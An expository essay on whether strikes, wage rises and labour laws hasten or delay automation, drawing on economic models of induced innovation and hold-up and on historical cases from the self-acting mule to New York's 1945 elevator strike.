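# Does Resistance to Automation Speed It Up?

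## How resistance can speed up or slow down automation

Automation means having a machine or a program do a task that a person did before. Workers and governments have often resisted it. Workers strike, ask for higher pay, or write clauses into their contracts about who may run which machine. Governments set minimum wages, make dismissal expensive, or require a person to be present. Many of the people who do these things are not thinking about machines. A strike over pay still counts as resistance here because it makes labour more expensive or less reliable, and employers consider both when deciding whether to automate.

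One common view is that resistance protects jobs by keeping machines out, and another is that it backfires by speeding up automation. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg found the second view throughout the writing of nineteenth-century England. Karl Marx and Samuel Smiles, an admiring biographer of engineers who shared almost none of Marx's politics, both thought that strikes had led to the invention of new machines.

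### What counts as speeding up

Resistance speeds up automation if employers automate earlier than they would have without it, but nobody can observe when they would have automated otherwise. A mill that installs machines a year after a strike may have ordered them before the strike, or may have been waiting for a price drop that then came. Much of the popular argument that resistance backfires relies on the order of events, which proves very little.

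It also matters whether resistance is supposed to have sped up the invention of a new machine or its adoption by employers, which often comes decades later. A patent doesn't put anyone out of work by itself because, as the National Academies point out, new technologies affect the economy only through the firms and people who adopt them. In *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, a study of strikes and patents in industrial England, Aurich and Dittmar (2023) note that the gap between a patent and its use was typically long and varied a great deal.

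Resistance can hasten an invention and delay its adoption, even in a single dispute. Rosenberg cites a strike by gun-barrel welders that led their employer, a Birmingham manufacturer named Osborne, to try shaping the barrels between grooved rollers instead. The method worked. Twelve hundred welders then marched on his house with their forge hammers and threatened to destroy it. Soldiers put down the disturbance, and guards stood over the mill for days. If the march had succeeded, it would have delayed the adoption of the rollers.

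Finally, Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, distinguishes how fast a technology spreads from how far it eventually spreads. A wage rise might bring a machine into every factory five years sooner without changing the eventual number of machines. Those five years matter a great deal to a worker aged 60, but very little to an economist asking what the industry will look like in 2050.

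### Why resistance might bring machines forward

The simplest way resistance can speed up automation is by making labour more expensive. Suppose a machine is already on sale but costs a little more than the worker it would replace. Nobody seriously disputes that if a wage rise makes the worker more expensive than the machine, the employer will switch to the machine to produce the same output.

The British economist John Hicks went further in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In a passage Rosenberg quotes, he argued that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves whatever has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. The economist W. E. G. Salter, whom Rosenberg also quotes, objected that employers want to cut total costs, and a dollar saved on fuel is worth as much to them as a dollar saved on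 wages. He argued that higher wages therefore give inventors no more reason to look for ways to save labour than to save anything else.

Rosenberg replies that firms cannot look everywhere for savings. They always want to cut costs, but that wish does not determine where their engineers spend their time. He called the things that do "focusing devices", and most of his examples have nothing to do with workers. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, where the previous maximum for heavy cuts had been about 22. Existing lathes could not stand the strain. Everyone in the trade could see the weak point, and within a decade its engineers had redesigned the lathe around the new steel.

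Rosenberg argued that strikes also focus owners' attention, by showing them which input they could lose. He suspected that the "nuisance value" of strikes mattered more than wages. Owners feared an interruption that they could neither predict nor control, and they may have reacted more sharply to the threat of a loss than to an equal chance of gain. Laws can focus attention too. When Sweden restricted the pollution of streams, its pulp producers had to find uses for their waste liquor, and the recovery process gave them an advantage over Canadian and American competitors.

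Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples prove nothing by themselves and that "new constraints are good for you" is nonsense as a general rule. His argument needs evidence that separates the effect of fearing stoppages from the effect of high wages, since strikes and high wages tend to occur together. Aurich and Dittmar find that patenting in an industry rose with reports of strikes there, even when they hold that industry's wages and output constant, which is what one would expect if stoppages matter in their own right.

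The remaining channel is hold-up, which is workers' power to claim part of the return on a plant by threatening not to run it. Workers gain this power once the employer has sunk costs in the plant, meaning money already spent that the employer cannot recover if production stops. An employer who expects hold-up has a reason to buy machines that run without workers.

### Why it might hold them back

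But hold-up was originally an argument for the opposite conclusion. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) compares a firm and union that can sign a binding wage contract before the firm invests with a firm and union that cannot. Without the contract, any union power lowers investment, because the firm acts as if capital cost more than its purchase price. This difference grows as the union gets stronger. Shareholders are worse off than they would be with a binding contract, and so is the union once its power passes a certain level.

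This result comes from a particular model and has exceptions. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* describes one. If workers cannot tell which firms are productive, and can choose between firms only before the wage bargain, a firm may invest heavily to show that it is a good one to join. This extra investment can exceed the investment that hold-up discourages.

Vetoes block automation more directly. A union contract may forbid the employer to use a machine without consent, or a law may impose a human-operator requirement, meaning that a person must be present or do the task. Osborne's welders tried to impose a veto by force. Where a veto holds, the employer cannot install the machine however expensive labour becomes, at least until the union agrees to a price for its consent.

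Severance pay makes it more expensive to replace workers, so it ought to slow automation, but the evidence is mixed. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied nineteen Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found fewer robots where the law protected workers more strongly against dismissal, though they called the results "not conclusive" in a 2021 summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law. The economist Giorgio Presidente has reported opposite results in two papers. *Labor Services At Will* (2017) found more robots under strict dismissal law, while *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2019) found fewer. The effect might go either way because severance pay also makes hiring risky, which could encourage firms to automate. An employer who takes on a worker in a good year may have to pay to let that worker go in a bad one. This risk matters most to a firm planning a new plant,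 while the cost of replacing current staff matters most to a firm with an old one.

Finally, the employer may respond to expensive labour by closing the plant or moving the work elsewhere, neither of which has to involve new machines. Both also distort the statistics on automation. If the least automated plants in an industry close, the number of robots per remaining worker rises even if no one has bought more robots.

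### Acemoglu's condition

Hicks and his critics disagreed about whether expensive labour encourages invention. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, gives a condition for when it does, based on how technology changes the marginal product of labour, the extra output a firm gets from one more worker. If better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labour saving, and scarce labour encourages technological advance. If better technology raises it, the technology is strongly labour complementary, and scarce labour discourages advance. In symbols, if output is G(L, θ), where L is labour and θ is the level of technology, scarcity encourages advance when ∂²G/∂L∂θ is negative.

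High wages can discourage new technology. They reduce the number of workers who would use a new tool and the profits of the firms that would buy it. When the tool makes each worker more valuable, both effects discourage its development. This happens in most standard models of economic growth. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is a product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power, expensive labour always discourages technological advance. In models where machines take over tasks one by one, high wages tend to encourage it.

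The same result holds for a minimum wage set above the market level if, in addition, employers hire fewer workers as the wage rises even after technology has adjusted. Acemoglu works through an example in which technology shifts tasks from labour to capital. Raising the wage from its market level of 4 to a minimum of 5 moves the technology index from 0.75 to 0.80 and cuts employment by almost half. Total output may rise or fall, depending on the other terms in the model. So even where resistance spurs invention, the effect can be modest compared with the fall in employment.

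### Presidente's wage equation

Grout's argument says that strong workers mean less investment, and the case for backfiring says that they mean more machines. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, reconciles the two with a short model. A firm pays for its plant and equipment, then hires a worker, and only then bargains over the wage. The wage comes out as

w = β[pf(k) − rk(1 − σ)]

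where:

- w is the wage.
- β is the worker's bargaining power, between 0 and 1.
- p is the price of the product.
- k is the amount of capital the worker uses, and f(k) is what one worker produces with it, so pf(k) is the value of that output.
- r is the cost of each unit of capital, so rk is the whole capital bill.
- σ is the fraction of that bill which the firm loses if production does not take place. At σ = 0 the firm can get all its money back; at σ = 1 it can get none.

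The equation follows from what each side gains by agreeing. If production goes ahead, the firm earns pf(k) − w − rk. If it does not, the firm loses σrk, so the firm's gain from agreement is pf(k) − w − rk(1 − σ). The worker, who by assumption earns nothing elsewhere, gains w. Presidente applies the Nash bargaining rule, a standard formula for dividing a joint gain according to bargaining power. The two gains add up to pf(k) − rk(1 − σ), and the worker gets a share β of this total.

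Suppose a worker and a machine together produce $100,000 a year, the machine costs $40,000 a year, and β is one half. If the firm could resell the machine at no loss, the wage is half of $60,000, or $30,000. If the machine has no resale value, the wage is half of $100,000, or $50,000. The extra $20,000 arises only because the firm can't recover the machine's cost by selling it. Now suppose β rises to 0.7. The wage rises by $12,000, to $42,000, with the resellable machine, and by $20,000, to $70,000, with the one that can't be resold. In the second case the firm loses $10,000 a year, and it would not have bought the machine had it known β would rise.

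Firms do know, which is why the model predicts less investment in machines that need workers. Each extra unit of capital raises the wage, so the firm stops buying earlier. It invests only up to the point where

pf′(k) = r[1 − β(1 − σ)] / (1 − β)

with f′(k) standing for the extra output from one more unit of capital. When nothing is sunk, the right-hand side is simply r and the last unit has to earn what it costs. When everything is sunk and β is one half, the right-hand side is 2r. The last unit has to earn double its cost. This is Grout's result again, the inflated price of capital.

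In the model, robots make products without workers, so there is nobody to bargain with and robots' output does not enter the wage equation. As β or σ rises, goods made by workers become more expensive relative to goods made by robots, and firms automate more products, starting with the easiest. When workers have more bargaining power, firms therefore use more robots and less of every other kind of equipment. Presidente also finds this pattern, with exceptions, in international data.

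In the model, bargaining power has no effect on the choice of robots when σ is zero, meaning that the firm can recover its capital. Even a strong union then shares only what is left after the machine is paid for. Hicks's channel, in which expensive labour encourages automation, does not depend on sunk costs. So if automation followed union strength in industries with few sunk costs, that would be evidence for Hicks's channel and against hold-up.

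The argument also assumes that robots escape hold-up. Presidente defends this by arguing that industrial robots are reprogrammable, have a second-hand market and are often rented, and that the engineers who maintain them are less prone to conflict with management. This is reasonable for a robot arm, but much less so for a custom-built line that only a handful of technicians can keep running. Those technicians can hold up the firm as effectively as welders could, so strong labour would discourage firms from buying the line, as it does with other equipment vulnerable to hold-up. Presidente similarly says that firms facing strong labour might be reluctant to buy collaborative robots, which assist workers instead of replacing them.

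### One worker and one machine

The channels can all affect a single decision. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine would do the same job for $60,000. The employer keeps the worker. A 10% raise brings the worker's cost to $55,000, which is still cheaper than the machine.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of a stoppage that would cost the employer $200,000. That adds an average of $10,000 a year, bringing the worker's full cost to $65,000 and making the machine less expensive. It took both the raise and the risk, since the risk alone would have brought the worker's cost only to $60,000, the break-even point. But if the employer must also pay the worker $100,000 in severance, that adds $10,000 a year to the cost of the machine over ten years, ignoring interest. The machine then costs $70,000 a year, and the worker keeps the job.

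That settles only today's decision. To study timing, suppose the machine's price falls by 5% a year and everything else stays the same.

| Situation | Worker, per year | Machine, per year | Cheaper today | Machine becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | $50,000 | $60,000 | Worker | After 4 years |
| Raise | $55,000 | $60,000 | Worker | After 2 years |
| Raise and stoppage risk | $65,000 | $60,000 | Machine | Now |
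| Raise, stoppage risk and severance | $65,000 | $70,000 | Worker | After 2 years |
| Severance alone | $50,000 | $70,000 | Worker | After 8 years |

The raise halved the wait for the machine, although it seemed to change nothing. Severance alone doubles the wait. With all three kinds of resistance in force, the machine arrives two years sooner than it would have with none, but an observer this year would conclude that resistance had saved the job.

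These calculations are too simple in at least two ways. First, multiplying 5% by $200,000 assumes that the employer cares only about averages. Rosenberg thought this was wrong about strikes in particular, because a firm that might not survive a strike next week can't count on its losses averaging out over the long run. Such an employer would pay well over $10,000 a year to remove the risk. Second, severance deters only an employer who wants to replace the worker soon, since one who can wait for the worker to retire may owe nothing.

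Both options could also lose money. If the job brings in only $58,000 a year after materials and rent, while the worker costs $65,000 and the machine costs $60,000, the employer does best to shut the operation down, and resistance has ended the job without automating it.

### Three tests for a case

If a machine already existed before a dispute, resistance cannot have caused its invention and can at most have sped up its adoption. To tell whether it did, we need to know how fast the machine was spreading before the dispute and whether its price was falling anyway. If the machine did not yet exist, there should be some evidence that an inventor started work because of the conflict. For example, Manchester cotton manufacturers facing a strike went to Richard Roberts, who built the self-acting spinning mule for them in 1825.

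If a single factory automates after a strike, it is unclear whether it would have automated anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing several factories, regions or industries, some with strikes or wage rises and some without, to see whether adoption rose more where resistance was stronger. The comparison can still mislead if workers organise most where machines already threaten them, because the machines are then causing the resistance. It is also safer to count machines than machines per worker, since closures and layoffs can raise machines per worker even when no machines are added.

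High wages and the fear of strikes lead an employer to buy a machine only if the employer is free to use it. If a contract or law prevents that, the same pressures are more likely to lead to a negotiation, in which the union agrees to the machine in exchange for pay, job guarantees or a share of the savings. How long the restriction holds back automation then depends on whether it covers the whole industry or an employer can open a new plant where the union has no members.

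## Strikes and new machines in nineteenth-century factories

Samuel Crompton invented the mule, a machine for spinning cotton, around 1779. A carriage carrying the spindles rolled outwards, stretching and twisting loose cotton into thread, and then rolled back while the spindles wound the thread up. By the 1820s steam or water powered most of the outward movement, but a man called the spinner still had to push the carriage back and control the winding. Because the thread built up in a cone, he had to keep changing the speed of the spindles as he pushed. If he misjudged the speed, the thread went slack or snapped.

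This skill made spinners hard to replace in a strike. By the early 1830s one spinner could run two mules at once with the help of a few children. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates that he produced nearly 1,800 hanks of thread a day. At 840 yards a hank, that is about 850 miles. A mill whose spinners walked out soon had nothing to sell, even if everyone else came to work.

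When Manchester's spinners struck in 1824, the year Parliament legalised unions, the manufacturers asked Richard Roberts, a maker of machine tools, for a self-acting spinning mule. According to an account of his life on Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, they visited him three times. Roberts told them that he knew nothing about cotton spinning, and like every other mechanic they consulted, he thought the job was impossible because earlier self-acting mules had all failed. On the third visit the manufacturers appealed to his business partner, Thomas Sharp, who supplied the firm's capital, and Roberts gave in. He patented his machine in March 1825, according to the Science Museum Group. It moved its own carriage in both directions and wound its own thread. An engineers' obituary, also on Grace's Guide, claimed that a child could look after a thousand threads on it.

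Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, wrote with delight in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints in part, that every improvement in machinery tends to do away with human labour or make it cheaper, by using women and children instead of men, or ordinary labourers instead of trained ones. He cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week in wages by using the self-acting mule to replace nearly 40 spinners, each paid about 25 shillings. Forty such wages come to £50, so the owner had apparently left out the price of the machines and the pay of the adolescents who would mind them. Ure concluded that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

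Marx agreed with Ure about almost everything, but he sided with the workers and Ure with the factory owners. Marx thought the self-acting mule had begun a new epoch in automatic machinery. In a passage that Aurich and Dittmar quote, he called machines "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes".

Part of this account holds up well. Aurich and Dittmar plot spinners' wages and find no rise before Roberts's invention, so the mill owners were responding to the stoppage rather than to more expensive labour, as Rosenberg's idea of strikes as "focusing devices" would predict. But the failed machines show that the idea of a self-acting mule was older than the strike. James Wheeler wrote in his 1836 history of Manchester that ingenious men had worked on mechanisation for 24 years, most eagerly when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one. The 1824 strike brought in Roberts, a first-rate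 engineer who had twice declined to work on the problem. Without the strike, someone would probably have solved it eventually, but perhaps much later.

### The mills were slow to buy the machine

Roberts's first version was not good enough. He patented an improved one in 1830, according to the Linda Hall Library, and *Cotton mule spinning after Richard Roberts* (2022) dates the first successful self-acting mule to that year. In the new version, a device called a quadrant adjusted the speed of the spindles as the cone of thread grew. The strike that had led manufacturers to seek Roberts's help was long over by then, but Manchester's spinners had struck again in 1829, which may have sped up the development of the second version too.

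According to estimates from the time, about 60 mills used self-acting mules in the mid-1830s, with 300,000 to 400,000 spindles between them. Crompton had counted 4.2 million mule spindles in 1811, and the industry had grown a lot since. So ten years after the strike, well under a tenth of mule spindles were self-acting. The firm built hundreds of the machines, but the Science Museum Group notes that Roberts made little money from them.

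One reason is that the ordinary mule kept improving. Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery and found that the average mule on sale had about 200 spindles in the late 1790s and more than 300 by the early 1830s. Spindles also ran faster, and each mule needed fewer people. Daily output per worker on mules rose almost sixfold between the 1790s and the early 1830s, and most of that rise did not come from Roberts's machine. A mill owner who thought his spinners cost too much could give each of them a longer mule, which was cheaper and safer than an unfamiliar machine.

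The self-acting mule's advantage also depended on how fine the thread was. Spinners measure fineness by the count, the number of hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which uses the records of fourteen firms, finds that the machine raised productivity mainly on counts below 40. Mills that spun fine thread had much less to gain, and some in Bolton still used hand mules late in the century. Money already spent on old mules explains less of the delay, because spinning machinery then lasted only about 7 to 13 years.

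The self-acting mule did not get rid of the adult men, who went on running the mules, now as "minders", for the rest of the century. The economist William Lazonick, in a 1979 article on industrial relations and the self-acting mule, argued that Ure and Marx had both mistaken employers' hopes for the actual outcome. Someone still had to keep the machine in adjustment and supervise the piecers, the children and youths who joined broken threads. Mill owners found it convenient to let the minder recruit, pay and drive the piecers himself, and because he earned piece rates, he had good reason to drive them hard.

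Men had also held the job for a long time. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* looks for the origins of their dominance in the records of a mill owner of the 1780s and 1790s, when people still worked the mule entirely by hand. The minders used their unions to defend their hold on the job. By the end of the nineteenth century they were among the best-organised workers in Britain, with agreed piece-rate lists in Bolton and Oldham.

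Spinners lost money at first. In the wage records that Aurich and Dittmar use, men on self-acting mules earned less than men on hand mules, and hand-mule spinners' wages fell after the new machine appeared. Mill owners therefore paid spinners less, but they did not get the mills run by children that Ure had promised. Some owners may have benefited without buying the machine, because spinners who knew it existed had less bargaining power in the next wage dispute.

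### Other machines that followed strikes

A 1982 article by the economic historian Tine Bruland on industrial conflict as a source of innovation covered the mule, calico printing and wool combing. In the last two cases, the basic machine was older than the conflict. Skilled men printed patterns on calico, a cotton cloth, with wooden blocks. They were strongly organised, and during disputes with them the masters turned to printing from engraved cylinders. Thomas Bell had patented a cylinder machine in 1783, so conflict in this trade probably encouraged adoption more than invention.

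The evidence from wool combing is less clear. Combers straightened long wool by hand before spinning, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes their strike at Bradford as the most severe of the contests that followed the legalisation of unions. Edmund Cartwright had patented a combing machine around 1790, and thousands of men in Bradford still combed by hand in the 1840s. Edward Tufnell, a factory commissioner hostile to unions, was therefore wrong to claim in 1834 that a strike the year before had caused the invention of the combing machine, and that the machine had "wholly superseded" the strikers. Strikes may well have prompted inventors to return to a machine that did not yet work properly, but the results took a long time.

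The evidence is better for the riveting machine. In 1837 boilermakers went on strike at the Manchester works of the engineer William Fairbairn, at a bad time for a stoppage. He later recalled that he argued with the men to no effect, then "determined to do without them" and do the work by machine. As both employer and inventor, Fairbairn knew why he had started the project, though he may have embellished the story.

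Employers also adopted existing machines for the same reason. The historian John Habakkuk thought English paper manufacturers adopted the Fourdrinier machine, which made paper in a continuous sheet, largely to break the power of their skilled workers.

### Counting strikes and patents

Stories like these are a biased sample, because people forget the strikes that didn't lead to machines. To try to avoid this bias, Aurich and Dittmar sorted more than 500 strike reports from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 by industry and year. They compared these with all English patents from the same period, sorted into 21 industries, which gave them 1,260 combinations of industry and year.

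Industries produced more patents than usual in years when *The Times* reported more strikes there than usual, after allowing for anything that affected every industry that year. Each extra strike report went with 1.2% more patents in industries generally and 2.3% more in textiles. At that rate, a year with ten extra reports would have had about a quarter more textile patents.

Workers also strike against machines, but patents in one year did not predict strikes in the next, which suggests that patents were not causing the strikes. Strikes did predict more patents a year later. If they had only hurried inventors into filing a few months early, patenting should have dipped that year instead.

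#### Before and after legal unions

The legalisation of unions in 1824 offers a further test. Aurich and Dittmar treat it as a shock from outside the economy, because a handful of MPs pushed it through almost unnoticed, expecting it to weaken unions. The prime minister told Parliament that he had not known what was in the bill. Francis Place, who designed it, wrote in 1825 that "combinations [unions] will soon cease to exist". Strikes surged instead, and in 1825 Parliament withdrew some of the new freedom but kept unions legal. If the fear of strikes encourages invention, each strike should have had a larger effect on invention once employers could no longer have union leaders jailed for organising. Historians think the old law had weighed most heavily on textile workers, so the effect should have appeared first in textiles.

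Two strike waves in textiles fit this prediction. Patenting rose only a little during the wave of 1818–19, which ended when the authorities jailed the union's leaders, and considerably more during the wave of 1824–25. Aurich and Dittmar find a similar general pattern when they leave out 1824 and 1825.

It is less clear how much stronger the link became. In the introduction to their paper, a preliminary draft, they write that each strike report after 1824 was associated with a further 7.6% more textile patents, but their main table gives 5.0%, or 6.0% if they compare only years within the same decade. These figures also overstate the change in textiles, because they measure it against other industries, where the link was getting weaker. The total effect for each group is the sum of the relevant terms in the table.

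| Extra patents per strike report | Before legalisation | After legalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles, comparing all years | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Textiles, comparing years within a decade | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Other industries, comparing all years | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Other industries, comparing years within a decade | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In other industries, the link between strikes and patents almost disappeared after 1824, which doesn't fit the argument well. If legal unions made strikes more frightening, the link might have stayed the same where the old law had mattered little, but it should not have weakened so much. Aurich and Dittmar find that independent machine makers took out a sharply rising share of textile patents after 1824 but hardly any elsewhere. Perhaps a strike leads quickly to a new machine only where there are engineers like Roberts to take the job. That would help explain the rise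 in textiles, but not why strikes in other industries had been associated with so many patents before 1824.

Textiles are also a single industry, so any other change there after 1824 that made its inventors more responsive to trouble would look the same in these figures as the effect of legalising unions.

#### Wages, booms and the quality of patents

Strikes tend to happen in good economic years, when workers have more to gain and firms have more money for new machinery. Green (1998), in *Lines of Conflict*, used working-class newspapers instead of *The Times* to count 294 labour disputes in London between 1790 and 1870, and found that the disputes roughly followed the economic cycle. A boom could therefore produce both strikes and patents.

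To deal with this, Aurich and Dittmar added output figures for seven industries, which made up about 90% of industrial production, and wage figures for four. The link in textiles after 1824 hardly changed, at between 3.5% and 3.7% per report. Wages had an effect of their own. A 1% rise in an industry's wages went with about 1.3% more patents later, as Hicks would have expected. So employers and inventors seem to have responded both to expensive labour and to the fear of losing it. But statisticians usually want several dozen groups before they trust the margins of error, and with only four industries the true margins are probably wider than those in the draft.

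Economic historians also disagree about how wages affected the earlier mechanization of spinning. Robert Allen argues that high British wages led to the first spinning machines of the 1760s. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider reply that hand spinners earned little and that their pay was not rising before the spinning jenny was invented.

Aurich and Dittmar also checked whether strikes had just produced a rush of worthless patents. They rated each patent's quality by how often Patent Office references, histories of technology and a biographical dictionary mentioned it. In textiles after 1824, each additional strike report was associated with 2.5% more patents in the bottom half of the quality ranking and 5.2% more in the top half. There was no clear relationship for the top 5%. The most important inventions probably take longer to develop than a strike lasts. Roberts, for example, needed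 another five years to get his machine right.

#### Whose work the patents changed

Aurich and Dittmar matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs, 13 of which had some sign of union activity before 1824. After legalisation, patents grew faster for the other 25 jobs, and the difference was larger in years with more strikes. One would expect the opposite if employers wanted to replace strikers. Aurich and Dittmar interpret the result as a shift towards methods that used workers less likely to organise.

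In cotton factories, pay for jobs that had been well paid before 1824 fell by more than 25% relative to pay for badly paid ones. Jobs that first appear in the wage records after 1824 paid about 10 shillings a week, half what the older jobs had paid in the 1820s. In Yorkshire, larger mills, whose owners had the most to fear from unions, employed a higher proportion of women and girls than smaller mills did.

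A patent affecting a job may replace the people who do it or create more work for them, and it is seldom clear from the patent which. In an appendix, Aurich and Dittmar also report that strikes in particular jobs led to more patents affecting those same jobs, which sounds more like replacement. Both could have happened at once, as they did with the self-acting mule, which took over the spinner's most skilled task and needed more children to help.

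Newspapers are an imperfect record of strikes. *The Times* covered major strikes, sometimes by reprinting reports from provincial papers, but missed many smaller ones. A long strike could also produce several reports, so the count partly measures how newsworthy a strike was. These repeated reports have little effect on the results, which are similar when Aurich and Dittmar record only whether an industry had any strike reports in a given year.

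Relying on patents is a bigger problem, because they record invention rather than adoption, and many inventors never patented their machines. Aurich and Dittmar found no clear evidence that strikes affected investment. Their study is good evidence that strikes encouraged invention in textiles, but it leaves open whether mills automated any sooner.

### McCormick's moulding machines

A strike in Chicago in the 1880s seems to have led a company to install machines that did worse work than its skilled workers. The political theorist Langdon Winner described the case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), drawing on the labour historian Robert Ozanne's study of the McCormick company's papers. McCormick made harvesting machinery, and its foundry depended on skilled moulders, who prepared the moulds for iron castings. In 1885 the unionised moulders struck over a wage cut and won. Cyrus McCormick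 Jr. then installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were new and largely untested, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick hoped they would "weed out the bad element among the men". They produced worse castings at a higher cost. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union had gone.

McCormick's remark is the best evidence that he bought the machines to get rid of the union. The machines' failure doesn't prove it, since a manager who expected an untested machine to save money could have been just as disappointed. But if Ozanne is right, the usual comparison between the cost of a machine and the cost of a worker leaves out McCormick's reason for buying. He accepted more expensive castings for three years to get a foundry without a union, and then no longer needed the machines. Resistance brought automation forward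 in this case, but only temporarily.

### Machine-breaking

Some workers attacked the machines directly. The historian Jeff Horn notes that many accounts of industrialisation treat even the Luddite movement of 1811–17 as a minor and temporary obstacle. The Swing riots of 1830 probably hindered machines more. Farm labourers, mostly in southern and eastern England, destroyed nearly 400 threshing machines, which had been taking away their main winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth showed in 2020 that riots were more likely where farmers had adopted the machines, so in this case automation had caused the resistance. The courts sent 19 men to be hanged and nearly 500 to Australia, but many farmers did not replace the destroyed machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged the labourers by far the most effective machine-breakers of the century. It is hard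 to say how long the riots delayed mechanisation, because some farmers had little reason to replace the machines anyway. Farm labour in the south was cheap, and farmers paid local taxes to support unemployed men. By the 1850s threshing machines were spreading again, many now driven by steam.

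## The 1945 elevator strike and the end of the operator

The automatic elevator is the standard American example of a strike that led to a machine, as the self-acting mule is the British one. In the usual story, New York's elevator operators went on strike in September 1945, the city came to a halt, and building owners replaced the operators with push buttons. Henn (2015) told this story on National Public Radio in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. He said that driverless elevators had existed since 1900 but people hated them. After the strike cost New York $100 million in lost taxes, he said, owners demanded a change and manufacturers set out to win passengers over. Gizmodo repeated the figure and wrote that "it was then that driverless elevators replaced hand-operated ones".

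The operators did shut down much of Manhattan, and most of their jobs were gone within twenty years. But the strike probably contributed less to those losses than the story suggests.

### The strike and its cost

The strike began on Monday 24 September, three weeks after the end of the Second World War. The historian Joshua Freeman, in *Working-Class New York* (2000), counts 15,000 strikers, including doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. The dispute was over whether building owners would accept contract terms recommended by a panel of the War Labor Board, a federal agency. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers.

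Of the more than 1.5 million people who missed work, a quarter of a million were garment workers and others in the clothing trades. They stayed out because of what Freeman quotes as "an unwritten law" to respect picket lines, not because of the stairs. *Smashing Solidarity* (Parziale, 2021) argues that historians have paid too little attention to this kind of support between unions. Such support also limits how much automatic elevators could have helped the owners. The elevators would have carried a garment worker to the twentieth floor, but porters and doormen could still have picketed the entrance.

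In Freeman's book, the $100 million figure is an estimated loss to the economy, not lost taxes. He writes that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, which comes to less than $50 million over six days, and the government presumably collected some of that later. Someone seems to have confused the two figures. Freeman does not say in the text who made the $100 million estimate, and it cannot be traced further back. On the strike's fifth day, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia said only that it had cost employers and workers millions of dollars, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945), a wire report printed in New Zealand.

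The estimate seems plausible, since it works out to about $13 per person per day for 1.5 million people over five working days. But most of that loss fell on tenants and their employees, not on the landlords who decided which elevators to buy.

### Automatic elevators before the strike

*The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes a push-button system that a Boston engineer patented in 1886. By the early 1900s, people were riding push-button elevators without an operator in private houses and small apartment buildings. Passengers called the car, pressed a button for their floor, and opened and closed the doors themselves when getting in and out. The car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly, so it could not have handled the morning rush in a tall office building.

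Engineers had solved the levelling problem by the early 1920s. In 1925 a team at Otis, the leading elevator manufacturer, applied for patents on a system that stored everyone's calls and picked up all the passengers going the same way in a single trip. One version kept an operator to press the buttons and work the doors, while another, described in Elevator World, had no operator. It could also run several cars together, stopping only one for each call and bringing more into service as demand rose.

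Skyscrapers got elevators with operators. Popular Science reported in 1931 that Otis had first installed its "signal-control" elevators in New York about six years earlier, in the Standard Oil Building, and later in the Chrysler Building. The version without operators went mostly into buildings with less traffic, such as apartment houses. An architecture magazine wrote in 1926 that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways", and saving wages was already one of its selling points. Gray quotes an Otis representative who told building managers in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total.

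Owners also had repeated strikes to worry about. Thousands of New York operators walked out in 1920. In 1934 building workers formed a new union, Local 32-B, and struck that November in about 400 buildings in the garment district, according to the union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*. In March 1936 more than 10,000 strikers stayed out for two weeks before accepting a compromise, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936) reported. Operators at Radio City struck in 1943, affecting buildings where 27,000 people worked, according to the Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943).

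Big office buildings kept their operators after each of these strikes. Any fear the strikes caused was not enough by itself to make owners automate, because few developers were putting up new office buildings during the Depression and the war, and the automatic elevators of the time were not good enough for rush hour.

### What the elevators of 1950 added

In 1950 Otis put the first high-speed elevators without operators into service in Dallas, according to American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025). To work in a busy office building, these elevators had to take over several decisions from people.

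Someone had to decide which car went where. In older buildings, a supervisor called a starter oversaw the cars as they left the lobby at regular intervals. Group control made these decisions automatically for all the cars. Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011) describes a New Orleans building, opened in October 1950, where whenever one car left the ground floor, another started down from the top to replace it. Time's *Goods & Services* column reported on an Otis system in Evanston, Illinois, that favoured upward trips in the morning and downward trips at closing time.

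Operators also knew when a car was full and could skip floors where people were waiting. Some automatic systems judged this by the passengers' total weight, but people's weights vary a lot. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes an alternative that the engineer Charles Lerch designed in 1953, a floor of spring-mounted panels that measured how much of its area people occupied.

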